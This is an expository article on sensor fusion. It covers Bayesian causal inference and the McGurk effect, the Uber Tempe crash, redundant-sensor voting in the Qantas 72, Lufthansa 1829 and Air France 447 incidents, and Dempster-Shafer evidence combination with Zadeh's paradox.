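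Probabilistic data association weights each reading inside the gate by the probability that it came from the tracked object, keeps some probability for the case that none did, and updates the track with the weighted average. A joint version does this for all tracks together, so that the same reading cannot count in full toward two tracks. Because these methods don't commit to one pairing, they are useful among stray radar returns, where a single wrong choice could pull a track away from its object.

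Trackers that weight each pairing by its probability fail when objects are close together. Suppose two people are predicted to be at 40 and 41 metres, the readings are exactly 40 and 41, every standard deviation is 2 metres, and there are no stray or missing returns. The correct pairing then has a probability of 53% and the crossed one 47%, so each track moves towards a blend of both readings. After one update the tracks are at 40.23 and 40.77 metres. The gap between them has nearly halved although both readings were perfect, and repeated updates can merge the tracks at a point between the two people. This is a smaller version of the 50-metre error, because the tracker has again averaged over possibilities that exclude each other. Some trackers keep several pairings open and use later readings to choose between them, but even ten objects and ten readings can be paired in 3.6 million ways.

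### The probability of a common source

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a probability. Their subject was human perception. A person senses a light at direction x_V and a sound at direction x_A, and either one source produced both (C = 1) or two sources produced one each (C = 2). In the model, the position of any source follows a normal distribution with its centre straight ahead and a standard deviation of σ_P. Vision and hearing add independent errors with standard deviations σ_V and σ_A. If p_c is the probability of a common source before the person senses anything, Bayes' rule gives

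$$P(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p_c\, L_1}{p_c\, L_1 + (1-p_c)\, L_2}$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the two readings under one source and under two. Averaging over the unknown positions gives

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{D}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x_V-x_A)^2\sigma_P^2 + x_V^2\sigma_A^2 + x_A^2\sigma_V^2}{2D}\right]$$

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_P^2)}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{x_V^2}{2(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)} - \frac{x_A^2}{2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_P^2)}\right]$$

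with D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P². Only L₁ contains the gap between the readings, which is why a wide gap counts against a common source. To locate the sound, the model computes one estimate that fuses light and sound and another from the sound alone, then averages the two using the probabilities of one source and of two.

In the experiment, nineteen people saw a brief flash, heard a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions from 10° left to 10° right, and pressed buttons to report where each had been. The model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies with four fitted parameters: 2.14° for vision, 9.2° for hearing, 12.3° for the spread of sources, and 0.28 for p_c.

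With those values, if the light seems to come from straight ahead and the sound from 5° to the right, the probability of a common source is 37%. The sound alone would give an estimate of 3.2° (less than 5° because the model expects sources near the centre), and fusing it with the light would give 0.2°. Weighting these estimates by the probabilities of separate and common sources gives 2.1°. If the sound seems to come from 20° to the right, the probability of a common source falls to 14%. The estimate from sound alone is then 12.8°, the fused estimate is 1.0°, and the weighted result is 11.2°. The light therefore has less influence on the result in the second case.

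A model that always fuses explained 56% of the variance, and its average log likelihood was 311 below the causal model's. A model that never fuses was only 25 below, so constant fusion fits the data far worse than no fusion does. But the model without fusion couldn't explain how far the light pulled the sound's perceived location. When fitted on half of the data and tested on the other half, the causal model still explained 96% of the variance, so overfitting doesn't account for its good fit.

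Körding and colleagues then turned to an earlier experiment in which people also said whether they perceived one source or two. The model accounted for 72% of the variance in those judgements. It also reproduced the odd finding that people who perceived two sources tended to point to the side of the sound away from the light. This is a selection effect, much as with a gate, because people perceive two sources mainly on trials where a random error has shifted the sensed position of the sound away from the light. A later review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, reports that in many such experiments the influence of one sense on the other fades gradually as the distance between the signals grows, which doesn't fit a rule that always fuses.

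The same calculation works for the car. Suppose one object and two objects are equally likely beforehand, and two separate objects could each be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres away. If the camera and radar readings differ by 1 metre, the probability that they come from the same object is 93%, but at 20 metres it falls to about two in ten billion. Two objects become more probable than one at a difference of 6.5 metres, which is near the edge of the 95% gate. The model doesn't include the possibility of a broken sensor, so if a faulty radar causes a large difference, the calculation will still favour two pedestrians when there is only one.

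Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*, built the model into a machine. They combined an existing sound localiser with an existing visual object detector and compared rules for fusing their outputs. For every sound in the comparison, the camera image contained at least one object of a kind that could have made it, but in two-thirds of cases the real source was out of view. The errors below are in degrees.

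| Rule | All sounds | Source in view | Source out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 30.4 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| Always fuse | 61.5 | 12.7 | 89.2 |
| Fuse if less than 20° apart | 29.6 | 26.2 | 31.0 |
| Causal model | 29.5 | 25.4 | 31.2 |

Fusing every time doubled the error, a case of catastrophic fusion caused entirely by combining signals from unrelated objects. The causal model and a fixed gate of 20° both prevented this, and their overall errors differed by only about a tenth of a degree. Both missed most of the possible benefit. For sources in view, fusion could have cut the error by 15.4°, but the causal model cut it by only 2.75°. The sound localiser was probably often so far off that the right object looked unrelated, just as a tracker can reject a good reading because its own prediction is bad.

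### When people fuse signals that don't belong together

In 1976, McGurk and MacDonald described the best-known failure of human fusion. When a voice saying "ba" is played over a video of a mouth saying "ga", many people hear "da", which is in neither recording. One mouth could not have produced both signals, because "ba" requires closed lips and the lips in the video are open. But the voice and mouth coincide in time and place, and "da" is a reasonable compromise because it sounds rather like "ba" and looks rather like "ga".

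In *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect* (Magnotti and Beauchamp, 2017), 60 people listened to a voice saying "ba" while watching lips saying "ga", the McGurk pairing. They heard "da" on 40% of trials and "ba" on 57%. A model that always fuses the two signals predicted "da" on more than 99% of trials. Adding the probability that the voice and face belonged to different talkers lowered the prediction to 49%. The reverse pairing, a voice saying "ga" with lips saying "ba", is a harder test. People heard "ga" on 96% of trials and the causal model predicted 97%, because it gives this pair a much higher probability of coming from two talkers. People therefore seem to check whether the signals share a source, but the check often gives the wrong answer for the McGurk pairing.

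How often this happens varies widely. *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation* reports a rate of 98% in the original study and between 18% and 81% in later ones, and attributes much of the difference to the repeated syllables in the original recordings. Magnotti and Beauchamp's model covers only three syllables, so it is of limited use for explaining ordinary speech.

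A trained network can make a similar mistake without anyone having programmed a test for a common source. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, played McGurk recordings to 100 slightly altered copies of AVHuBERT, a network that transcribes speech from sound and video. The copies output something other than "ba" 59% of the time, compared with 56% for people given the same recordings. But people reported "da" and similar sounds about twice as often as the network, which often output no initial consonant. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the network and the brain combine speech in the same way.

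### The Tempe crash

Trackers must also decide whether the object they detect now is the one they detected a moment ago. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 did this badly. The NTSB's final report lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. Radar detected her first, and every later classification came from lidar.

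| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
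| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions that showed this. A single position gives no velocity, so after each change the software relied only on the new class's goal or treated her as stationary.

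Only her classification was ambiguous in this case, since a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night can produce returns that fit several classes. But the system was designed to discard her earlier positions and made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. An object moving sideways towards the car's lane is a hazard whether it is a bicycle or a person, and the positions would have shown that movement without any label.

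Uber had also designed the software to suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The software recognised this emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 19 metres during the delay. The operator got no alert until the delay ended. By then, the braking that Uber allowed the software to use could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it began to slow the car gradually. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

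The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The radar had first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so the sensors had delivered data early enough for this.

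## Voting among redundant sensors

In the earlier example, the camera reads 40 metres and the radar reads 60. A fault in either sensor would explain the gap equally well, so comparing two sensors is enough to detect a fault but not to tell which sensor has it.

Detecting a disagreement is useful on its own when there is a safe way to respond. The Australian accident report *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011) describes how the Airbus A330's flight control computers check themselves. Each has two separate channels that do the same calculations. If the results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing the affected task and another takes over, so it doesn't matter which channel was wrong. A car with only two distance sensors has no spare to take over, so it needs a third reading to choose between them.

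### Two out of three

With three sensors that each output yes or no, the simplest vote accepts whatever at least two of them output. Continuous readings such as distances rarely match exactly, so engineers often take the middle value, or median. If two working sensors read 40 and 41 metres and a faulty one reads 60, the median is 41. If the faulty sensor read 600 metres instead, the median would still be 41, while the average would rise from 47 to 227. As long as only one of the three sensors is faulty, the median equals a working sensor's reading or lies between the two working sensors' readings, so its error is never larger than that of the worse working sensor.

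When all the sensors are working, the median is somewhat less accurate than the average. For three independent sensors whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average has a standard deviation of 1.15 metres and the median 1.34. The median also gives imprecise sensors the same weight as precise ones, and it produces an answer even when no two sensors agree. For readings of 40, 50 and 60 metres, it is 50. Engineers therefore usually add a test for outliers. On the A330, if one unit's value differs from the median by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computers ignore the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight.

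### Marzullo's intervals

Voting on distances requires a definition of agreement. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) replaces each reading with an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns the full range between the smallest and largest values that at least n − f intervals contain.

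If at most one of three sensors is faulty, at least two of their intervals must contain the true distance. Suppose the camera gives 36 to 44 metres, the lidar 40 to 42 and the radar 58 to 62. Only the camera and lidar intervals overlap, so the true distance is between 40 and 42 metres. The radar's interval is outside this range, so the radar must be wrong.

Sometimes it is harder to tell which sensor is faulty. Suppose the camera gives 38 to 42 metres, the lidar 41 to 47 and the radar 46 to 50. The lidar overlaps with the camera between 41 and 42 and with the radar between 46 and 47. The camera and the radar can't both be right, but either could be the faulty one. The method returns 41 to 47 metres, even though the true value can't lie between 42 and 46, because Marzullo wanted a single interval that a control program could use like any other reading. With only two sensors, at 38 to 42 and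 58 to 62 metres, it returns 38 to 62, which contains the true value if either sensor is correct but is too wide to be of much use.

The number of faults the method tolerates depends on what a faulty sensor can do. The table gives the number of sensors needed to keep the answer narrow enough to be useful.

| Behaviour of a faulty sensor | Sensors needed for one fault | Sensors needed for two faults |
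|---|---|---|
| It fails in a way that the system can detect | 2 | 3 |
| It gives a wrong interval of acceptable width | 3 | 5 |
| It gives any interval, however wide | 4 | 7 |

The formulas for these rows are f + 1, 2f + 1 and 3f + 1. The middle row is ordinary majority voting. The last row is less obvious because a very wide interval looks harmless. Suppose the camera gives 38 to 42 metres, the lidar 41 to 45, and a broken radar 0 to 100. The radar adds a second vote to every point in the camera's or the lidar's interval, so the answer is 38 to 45 metres, wider than either working sensor's interval. A fourth sensor at 40 to 44 metres would narrow the answer to 40 to 44.

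The guarantee also requires a firm limit on a working sensor's error, but normally distributed errors have no limit. If engineers set each interval at two standard deviations either side of the reading, about 4.6% of a working sensor's intervals will miss the true value. With three healthy, independent sensors, two or more intervals will miss it at the same time in about 0.6% of readings, or about once every 17 seconds at ten readings a second. At three standard deviations, this happens only about once every 76 minutes, but the intervals are 50% wider.

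### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

A car with two sensors can brake if either detects a person in the road, or only if both do. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty roads, and the errors are independent. The "either" rule misses a pedestrian only when both sensors do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but its false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The "both" rule misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pedestrians and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01² = 0.01%.

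Which rule is better depends on how often a pedestrian is present. If there is one in every 1,000 decisions, then over 100,000 decisions the "either" rule misses one pedestrian and brakes unnecessarily 1,988 times, while the "both" rule misses 19 and brakes unnecessarily ten times. Adding a third sensor with the same error rates and using a two-out-of-three vote would result in about three misses and 30 unnecessary brakings, which is why designers are often willing to pay for the extra sensor.

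All of these figures change when the sensors tend to err together. For two sensors that each miss a share p of pedestrians, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

False alarms follow the same formula. The table below uses the same correlation for both kinds of error. The two-out-of-three columns assume that a shared cause sometimes gives all three sensors the same output, and that the sensors otherwise err independently.

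| Correlation | Either: misses | Either: false alarms | Both: misses | Both: false alarms | Two of three: misses | Two of three: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.79% | 17.2% | 0.21% | 4.2% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% | 14.5% | 0.51% | 6.4% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

Correlated errors do the most damage to the benefit for which designers chose a voting rule. At a modest correlation of 0.2, misses nearly triple under the "either" rule and false alarms rise 21-fold under the "both" rule, while the "either" rule's false alarms and the "both" rule's misses fall only slightly. Correlation only limits the precision gained by averaging, but in voting it can make a failure common that was supposed to be negligible.

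Testing sensors one at a time won't reveal that they tend to fail together. Suppose each of two sensors misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 55% in fog, and there is fog 10% of the time. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. Fog causes a common-mode failure in this example, and a deliberate attack on several sensors at once would have a similar effect.

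### Qantas Flight 72

Aviation has used voting for decades, and investigators have published detailed accounts of its failures. Two of the three cases here involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so computers on modern Airbus aircraft push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit.

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values marked as valid. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. The pitch-down lasted seconds and threw most people who were not wearing seat belts to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt.

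According to the ATSB, the computers used the median for most quantities, but not for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with the third as a check. In December 1991, on a test flight of the closely related A340, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together and an early version of the software rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the software, and the new version worked like this:

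- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the third sensor. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft in a manoeuvre could safely fly on an old value.

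This method handled a sudden lasting error, a slow drift and a single spike. It failed if one spike ended within a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, the last good value was 2.3° and the second spike was 50.6°. The computers averaged the spike with sensor 2's correct 2.3° and got about 26°, which looked like a severe stall. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

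The software was designed on the assumption that bad data from one unit would either persist or pass quickly. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. Only one unit was faulty, so the basic condition for a two-out-of-three vote held throughout. A plain median would have ignored a 50.6° spike from one sensor while the other two read correctly. The failure came from exceptions that Airbus had added to protect the vote from a different problem.

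### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors failed on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, says that sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other at almost the same angle. The aircraft's computers kept using an angle of about 4.5°.

That was an ordinary value, and it did no harm for several minutes, but the computers push the nose down at a lower limit as the aircraft gets faster. By the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the limit had fallen to 4.2°. The computers lowered the nose in response to a stall that wasn't happening, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute even though the co-pilot was pulling back on his sidestick. The captain took over, pulled back fully and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower.

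About a minute after the nose began to drop, the computers rejected the third sensor's unit. The software compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three, and when two readings match, a differing third is always furthest from the average. If the third sensor read 1.5°, for example, the average would be 3.5°, so the frozen sensors would be off by 1° and the third by 2°. The computers already used only sensors 1 and 2 to calculate the angle, so the rejection didn't cause the descent, but it did remove the only unit whose readings contradicted theirs. Taking the median would not have helped either, because the middle value would also have come from a frozen sensor.

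The vote assumed that two sensors would not fail together with the same wrong value. According to the ATSB, Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 put the probability of two units giving wrong angles at once below one in a billion per flight hour, and Airbus had identified the same scenario for the A320 family, which includes the A321. A probability that small is hard to justify unless the failures are independent. If a sensor fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, two independent failures in the same hour have a probability of one in ten billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables a second sensor, the probability rises to one in ten million, a thousand times higher.

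The same two sensors had already stuck on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008, when water left inside them after rinsing froze in flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The BFU watched the manufacturer examine the sensors from the 2014 flight and reported no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why they stuck.

### Air France Flight 447

An aircraft's airspeed readings come from pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a region of ice crystals high over the Atlantic. The probes are heated, but crystals can enter faster than the heat can melt them, which makes the measured speed drop. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the speeds on the standby instrument and the right-hand display fell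 a few moments later.

Voting among three probes protects against one bad probe as long as the other two keep working. Ice crystals broke that condition by reaching all the probes at about the same time. The iced probes gave different readings, unlike the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight, so the computers could detect the conflict. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigators, says that the inconsistent speeds led the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to revert to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections, in which the aircraft could no longer prevent a stall by itself.

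With no trustworthy majority in the vote, the logic stopped using the data and left the flying to the pilots, which is roughly what a designer would want. But that is safe only if the pilots can take over. The BEA found that the pilots destabilised the flight path with their control inputs, didn't connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and recognised the deviation late. The aircraft crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

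The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold, so one working sensor is enough to trigger it. But the computers treat all three angles as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work. Low airspeed readings can therefore silence the warning even when all three angle-of-attack sensors are working.

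More probes of the same kind would not have removed the shared cause. A better check is a measurement that relies on different physics. The Lufthansa crew made such a check when they compared their indicated airspeed with the pitch and engine power that the handbook lists for it. Marzullo describes similar substitutes, such as calculating a temperature from a pressure gauge, or a train's position from the commands sent to it. A car that combines radar with cameras is protected only against causes that don't affect both.

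### Inspecting and correcting a voting rule

These accidents are also the best evidence for voting, because investigators could work out exactly what had gone wrong. Airbus fed candidate spikes into a simulation of the Qantas aircraft until the simulated elevators moved as the flight recorder showed. During the Lufthansa flight, technicians on the ground identified a likely cause within the hour. They first suggested switching off the third unit if necessary, which had no effect. After reviewing the readings, they suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen and suggested switching off their units, or perhaps just the second. The crew switched off the second, the computers reverted to alternate law, and the pilots no longer had to pull constantly on the sidestick.

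Engineers can also repair a written rule. After the Qantas accident, Airbus redesigned the angle-of-attack software and checked how the A330 and A340 handled other measurements. It found several weaknesses to repeated spikes, but none was significant, and all required one of the three units to be unavailable already. About five weeks after the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if the same thing happened, and European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day.

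Such failures are much harder to find in advance. The safety assessment of the A330's flight controls ran to more than 2,000 pages, and Airbus had concluded that the angle-of-attack software could withstand any failure of a single unit. No review, simulation or test flight revealed the problem with spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB points out that no test programme can cover every pattern of inputs to such a complex system, and that engineers would realistically have tested this pattern only if they had already suspected it. The problem is known to have caused a pitch-down only once, on the Qantas flight, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

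## Combining degrees of belief with evidence theory

In a yes-or-no vote, a camera that detects nobody because the road is dark counts the same as a camera with a clear view of an empty road. A single probability has a similar limitation. A 50% chance of a pedestrian could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, or evidence theory, represents these two cases differently. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory in a 1976 book.

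### Mass on sets of possibilities

The theory starts from a list of possibilities, such as pedestrian, vehicle and animal, of which exactly one is true. For each sensor, the software divides a total mass of 1 among sets of these possibilities. Mass on {pedestrian, animal} supports "one of these two" without favouring either. Mass on the full set represents ignorance. A camera in total darkness would have all its mass there, and combining it with another sensor would leave the other sensor's masses unchanged.

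The belief in a possibility is the mass on that possibility alone, and its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that include it. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, note that people usually interpret these as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. Suppose a thermal imager has a mass of 0.5 on pedestrian, 0.3 on {pedestrian, animal} and 0.2 on the full set. The probability of a pedestrian is then between 0.5 and 1, that of an animal between 0 and 0.5, and that of a vehicle between 0 and 0.2.

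To combine two sensors, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards K and rescales the rest to sum to one:

$$K = \sum_{X\cap Y=\varnothing} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad m(Z) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{X\cap Y=Z} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

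Suppose a thermal imager and a camera are used only to detect whether a person is present. The thermal imager assigns a mass of 0.8 to "person", the camera assigns 0.3 to "no person", and each leaves the rest of its mass unassigned. Multiplying the masses gives 0.56 for "person", 0.06 for "no person", 0.14 unassigned and 0.24 in conflict. Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.76, gives "person" a belief of 0.74 and a plausibility of 0.92.

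Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a situation in which these numbers are exactly right. Each source has decisive evidence with a probability equal to its mass, and is always correct when it does. Two sources therefore can't have decisive evidence for opposite answers, and discarding those impossible cases is ordinary conditioning. When both masses are large, nearly every case is discarded and the answer depends on the few that remain.

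### Zadeh's example with two sensors

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, and people have argued about it ever since. It works equally well with sensors. Suppose the thermal imager has a mass of 0.99 on pedestrian (A) and 0.01 on animal (C), while the camera has 0.99 on vehicle (B) and 0.01 on animal. The conflict is

$$K = 0.99\times0.99 + 0.99\times0.01 + 0.01\times0.99 = 0.9999$$

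The only product without conflict is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for animal. Dividing it by 1 − K gives 1, so the rule returns "animal" with certainty although each sensor gave it only 1%. Dezert and Smarandache, in *DSmT*, point out that the result is the same whether both sensors put 0.5 or one in a million on animal.

Ordinary probability gives the same result. If those numbers are treated as probabilities and the three possibilities were equally likely beforehand, multiplying them gives 0 for pedestrian, 0 for vehicle and 0.0001 for animal. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 makes animal certain. When all the mass is on single possibilities, Dempster's rule is this calculation.

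The zeros cause the problem in both calculations. The thermal imager's zero for vehicle means that a vehicle is impossible, and no evidence from another sensor can reverse that. If each sensor instead moved 0.001 of probability from its own top class to the other sensor's top class, multiplication would give about 48% for pedestrian, 48% for vehicle and 5% for animal. Testing can't justify a zero, because a sensor that never mistook a vehicle for a pedestrian in 1,000 trials could still do so about 0.3% of the time.

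### Discounting the sources

The theory's defenders accept that certainty in "animal" is the right answer to the question as posed. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, argues that if both sources are reliable and independent, each has ruled out the other's most likely answer, so only the third possibility is left. If the sources are only partly reliable, as they often are in applications, the masses should reflect that before they are combined. Rolf Haenni had replied to Zadeh in 2005 that the example modelled the situation incorrectly, and *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) proposed a general model of such sources within the theory.

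The simplest correction is discounting. If a sensor is unreliable with probability α, the software multiplies all its masses by 1 − α and adds α to the full set. With a discount of 10%, the thermal imager has 0.891 on pedestrian, 0.009 on animal and 0.1 unassigned, and the camera has the same numbers with vehicle in place of pedestrian. The products without conflict are then:

- pedestrian: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
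- vehicle: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- animal: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- unassigned: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These sum to 0.19, so K is 0.81, and dividing by 0.19 gives the 10% row below.

| Discount, thermal imager | Discount, camera | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Animal | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
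| 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even a discount of one in a thousand is enough to remove the absurd result. The last row is less comfortable, because the sensor with the smaller discount wins almost outright. Designers therefore have to know how the two sensors' reliabilities compare, and a discount measured by day will be wrong at night. (Some neural networks output masses of this kind afresh for each input.)

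The unassigned mass is also a poor measure of how badly the sensors disagree. It is 0.05 here and would be 0.01 if both discounted sensors had favoured pedestrian. K is a much better measure, at 0.81 here compared with 0.02 if they had agreed, but rescaling removes it from the result, so it is lost unless the software stores it separately. Philippe Smets proposed a version of the rule that doesn't rescale and keeps K as mass on the empty set.

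Dezert and Smarandache object that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original unsolved. That is true, but the modification replaces an input that no sensor could justify. They have a better case against his other suggestion, which they describe as letting the diagnoses overlap. A patient may have two diseases, but one object on the road can't be both a pedestrian and a vehicle. If the sensors have detected two different objects, the software made the mistake earlier, when it matched their readings to the same object.

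Discounting doesn't stop Dempster's rule from counting shared evidence twice. If two thermal imagers side by side each assign a belief of 0.8 to "pedestrian" and leave 0.2 unassigned, the rule raises the combined belief to 0.96, even if both are responding to the same warm tailpipe. Daniel considers it a common mistake to treat such sources as independent, and recommends some form of averaging when they are highly dependent.

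### A sensor with no influence

Tchamova and Dezert constructed an example to show that using Dempster's rule only when K is low isn't enough to avoid Zadeh's problem. Suppose the camera assigns 0.7 to pedestrian and 0.3 to {pedestrian, vehicle}, while the thermal imager assigns 0.5 to {pedestrian, vehicle} and 0.2 to animal, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. K is only 0.2, yet the combined masses are the same as the camera's. If the thermal imager's mass on animal rises to 0.9, K also rises to 0.9, and the result still doesn't change.

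The camera assigns no mass to any set that includes animal, which rules an animal out. With animal excluded, the thermal imager's masses don't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, so they add no information. Tchamova and Dezert reject this defence because it treats one source's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts the other source to fit. They call the effect "dictatorial power".

The example does show that a low K doesn't prove that both sensors affected the result. But the cause is another zero, which can be removed by discounting the camera by 10%. The final mass on animal is then 0.02 when the thermal imager assigns it 0.2, and 0.47 when the imager assigns it 0.9.

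Tchamova and Dezert also state as a theorem that the whole theory is wrong because its foundations contradict each other. Their proof relies on the case where K is 1 and the rule would have to divide zero by zero. That argument is much weaker, because two sources that are each certain of incompatible things can't both be reliable, so the contradiction is in the inputs. Ordinary probability gives no answer in that case either.

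### Sharing out the conflict

Many researchers have proposed replacing the rule instead of correcting the inputs. Ronald Yager's rule moves all of K to the full set. The rule of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets involved, so a conflict between pedestrian and vehicle becomes mass on {pedestrian, vehicle}. Dezert and Smarandache prefer proportional conflict redistribution (PCR), which splits each conflicting product between the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses they had. If one sensor has mass a on a set X, the other has mass b on a set Y, and X and Y have nothing in common, their product ab splits into

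$$ab\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}\ \text{ for } X, \qquad ab\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}\ \text{ for } Y$$

Each set's final mass is the sum of these shares and the non-conflicting products assigned to it, and no rescaling is needed. In Zadeh's example, the largest conflict, 0.9801 between pedestrian and vehicle, is split equally because both masses were 0.99. The conflict of 0.0099 between the thermal imager's "pedestrian" and the camera's "animal" is split 99 to 1.

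| Rule, without discounting | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Animal | Mass on larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the full set |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on {pedestrian, vehicle}, 0.0099 on each other pair |
| PCR | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | None |

PCR gives a sensible-looking answer for any level of conflict, even when K is 1, but if software adds sensors one at a time, the result depends on their order. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order. Suppose two sensors have 0.9 on pedestrian and 0.1 on vehicle, and a third has the reverse. Dempster's rule always gives 0.9 for pedestrian. Applying the two-sensor PCR formula step by step gives 0.55 if the two agreeing sensors come first, and 0.78 if one of them comes last. To avoid this, the software has to keep the earlier products and redistribute the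 conflict again whenever a reading arrives.

PCR also prevents reasoning by elimination. If both sensors were reliable, the object would have to be an animal, but PCR puts nearly all the mass on the other two possibilities, each of which one sensor had ruled out. PCR never assigns any of the conflict to the full set, so even extreme disagreement doesn't increase the stated ignorance. Smarandache and Dezert concede in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* that every combination rule is ad hoc to some degree.

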